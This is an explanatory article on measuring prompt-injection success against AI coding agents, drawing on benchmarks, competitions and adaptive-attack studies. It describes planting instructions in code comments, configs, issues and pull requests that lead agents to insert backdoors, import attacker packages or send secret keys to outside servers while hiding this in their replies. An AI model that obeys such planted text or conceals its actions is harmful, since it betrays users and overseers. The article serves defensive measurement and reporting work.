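The attacks in *MCPSecBench* were not adaptive, and several did not depend on how a model reads text. One intercepted network traffic, and another counted as a success when an outdated configuration stopped a server from connecting. Success rates also differed widely between products, which the average does not show. A direct request to reveal a credential always worked on Cursor but never on Claude Desktop.

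The other possible basis is a table of six detectors under adaptive attack, which Maloyan and Namiot credit to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The six rates average 86%, but they do not match the original results:

| Detector | Success rate in the review | Success rates in Nasr and colleagues, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | 75–99% |
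| PIGuard | 89% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | 56–90% |
| TaskTracker | 85% | Not tested |
| Instruction detection | 82% | Not tested |

Nasr and colleagues tested these detectors on simulated office and travel tasks, not on coding tools. The review also gives the wrong success rate for stealing data in AIShellJack, the rule-file experiment by Liu and colleagues. The review's figure is 84%, but the actual rate was 56%, the lowest for any type of goal.

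The review's general warning is much better supported than its number. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences they studied, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero in the original tests.

Later reports have repeated the review's figures. The title of AI Productivity's *AI Coding Agents Have an 85% Prompt Injection Success Rate Problem* applies the figure to coding agents in general, although the article attributes it to a review of 78 studies and limits it to adaptive attacks. *42 Ways to Hack Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses the detector table's range of 78 to 93%. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* makes only the more cautious claim that adaptive attacks can bypass many published defences.

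### A public competition with 271,588 attempts

The largest set of comparable trials comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. In those, participants planted text in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions to try to make the agent do something harmful, such as adding a backdoor to the code.

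An attempt counted as successful only if it passed the scenario's checks. In most scenarios, a program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model checked that the agent's final reply did not reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They averaged 2.5% in coding scenarios, 4.8% for agents using other tools, and 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface.

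These rates are lower than those in other experiments, partly because they include every failed attempt by every participant, skilled or not. An attempt also counted as a failure if the participant saw the response and decided not to submit it. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

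The competition also favoured the attackers in other ways. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that mixed planted instructions with direct requests from the user, so its results cover more than planted instructions. The models in the late 2025 competition are all old now, but Gray Swan has repeated that competition several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new three-week contest targets the agent software that companies release.

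### The model and the attacker

The PackHallu experiment, which made agents import an attacker's package, averaged a 79% success rate on five open models. The replay of real GitHub attacks used newer commercial models, and newer models often resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

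A model's size and general ability are less reliable predictors of its resistance to attack. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the success rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. Across all the models, however, the link between ability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than ability.

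The attacker's effort can make an even larger difference. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini without any added defence. A standard attack template never worked, but an automated search that rewrote the text after each failure, with up to 800 attempts, succeeded in 75% of cases. Successful searches typically took about 58 attempts. PackHallu also refined its text automatically, whereas people wrote the attacks in the GitHub replay and may have had no chance to practise on those models.

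### The task, the permissions and the tools

The same agent can be much more vulnerable on one task than on another. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put malicious code into copies of 20 real projects and gave them to Codex with GPT-5.4. They counted an attack as successful if a secret reached a test server. This happened in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug.

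In both tasks the malicious code was in a test file or in a script that the test file started. Running the tests triggered it, as it would have for a developer working by hand. Much of the 45.5% may therefore reflect the ordinary danger of running a stranger's code. Zhu and colleagues counted the agent's warnings separately and found that it rarely warned when running tests.

Confirmation prompts affect an attack's success rate only if someone might refuse. The main AIShellJack and PackHallu tests let agents act without asking, so they measure what happens when nobody intervenes. Maloyan and Namiot rated Claude Code's vulnerability as low partly because it required confirmation. That reason is out of date because Claude Code's default mode now rarely asks for it.

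Tests on mock tools can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. Malicious tool descriptions worked much better on imitations of coding agents than on the real products, which had additional protections. The GitHub replay may have understated the success rate, because it recorded only one response from each model. In the Gray Swan competition, the coding scenarios used conversations from real coding tools and had the lowest success rate. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these conversations resembled the models' safety training more closely than the simulated ones.

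### One set of trials, three success rates

Suppose a researcher plants an instruction in an issue that tells an agent to send a secret key to an outside server. The researcher runs 100 trials, with these invented results:

- In 40 trials, the model ignores the instruction or warns about it.
- In 25, it recommends the command in its reply but does not try to run it.
- In 35, it recommends the command and requests a tool call to run it. The user refuses 15 of these requests, the sandbox blocks 8, and the key reaches the server in the other 12.

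| What counts as success | Successful trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests the command | 25 + 35 = 60 | 60% |
| The model requests the tool call | 35 | 35% |
| The key reaches the attacker | 12 | 12% |

The 60% figure is relevant to a coding assistant whose user copies commands into a terminal. The 35% measures the model's behaviour as an agent, and the 12% measures the whole product with this user and this sandbox. The GitHub replay counted requested actions, while Zhu and colleagues counted only secrets that arrived.

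Requiring the attack to stay hidden lowers the success rate further. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the required conditions in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%.

Errors in judging add another difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues show how an imperfect judge changes a reported rate:

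reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If *a* is 50%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 30%, the reported rate is 60%. For a second model with the same true rate, *t* might be 76% and *f* 16%, which gives a reported rate of 46%. The second model appears much safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

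### From 2% to 64% in fifty tries

If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The same attack would have a success rate of 2% in a study that counts single attempts and 64% in one that allows 50 attempts per case. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two methods for getting harmful answers from a chatbot. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first could use the best of 392 responses and the second had only one.

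The 64% also assumes that every planted text is equally likely to work. In practice, some may work often and others never. The table shows four ways to get an average success rate of 2%, assuming that the attacker picks one text at random and tries it 50 times.

| How the 2% average arises | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every text works 2% of the time | 64% |
| Half the texts work 4% of the time and the rest never | 44% |
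| One text in 10 works 20% of the time and the rest never | 10% |
| One text in 50 always works and the rest never | 2% |

The competition shows that such differences matter. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios (80%), but they broke 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which accounts for some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

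Attackers who learn from failure can do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. In the competition, successes against some models rose faster once participants had found a text that, with small changes, worked in many scenarios. Testing a tool with fifty successive revisions of an issue can therefore produce more successes than testing it with fifty copies, even if the first attempt has a 2% chance in both tests.

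### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and type of attack. For coding tools, readers need the following details before they can compare one rate with another:

- the product, model and versions, the date of the test, and any reasoning or safety settings
- what the attacker knew and could change, and whether the attacker tuned the text on the same agent
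- the number of attempts per case, and whether the rate counts attempts or cases
- the user's request, where the planted text appeared, and whether the agent had to read it
- which actions needed confirmation, who or what answered the prompts, and which filters and sandboxes were on
- which tools were real and which were simulated
- whether success meant a suggestion, a tool call or completed harm, and whether the attack had to stay hidden
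- who or what judged success, and how often that judgement was wrong
- which trials the researchers left out, and how they counted crashes and missing answers
- the number of different attacks and projects as well as the total number of runs, with a margin of error
- how often the same action occurred without the planted text
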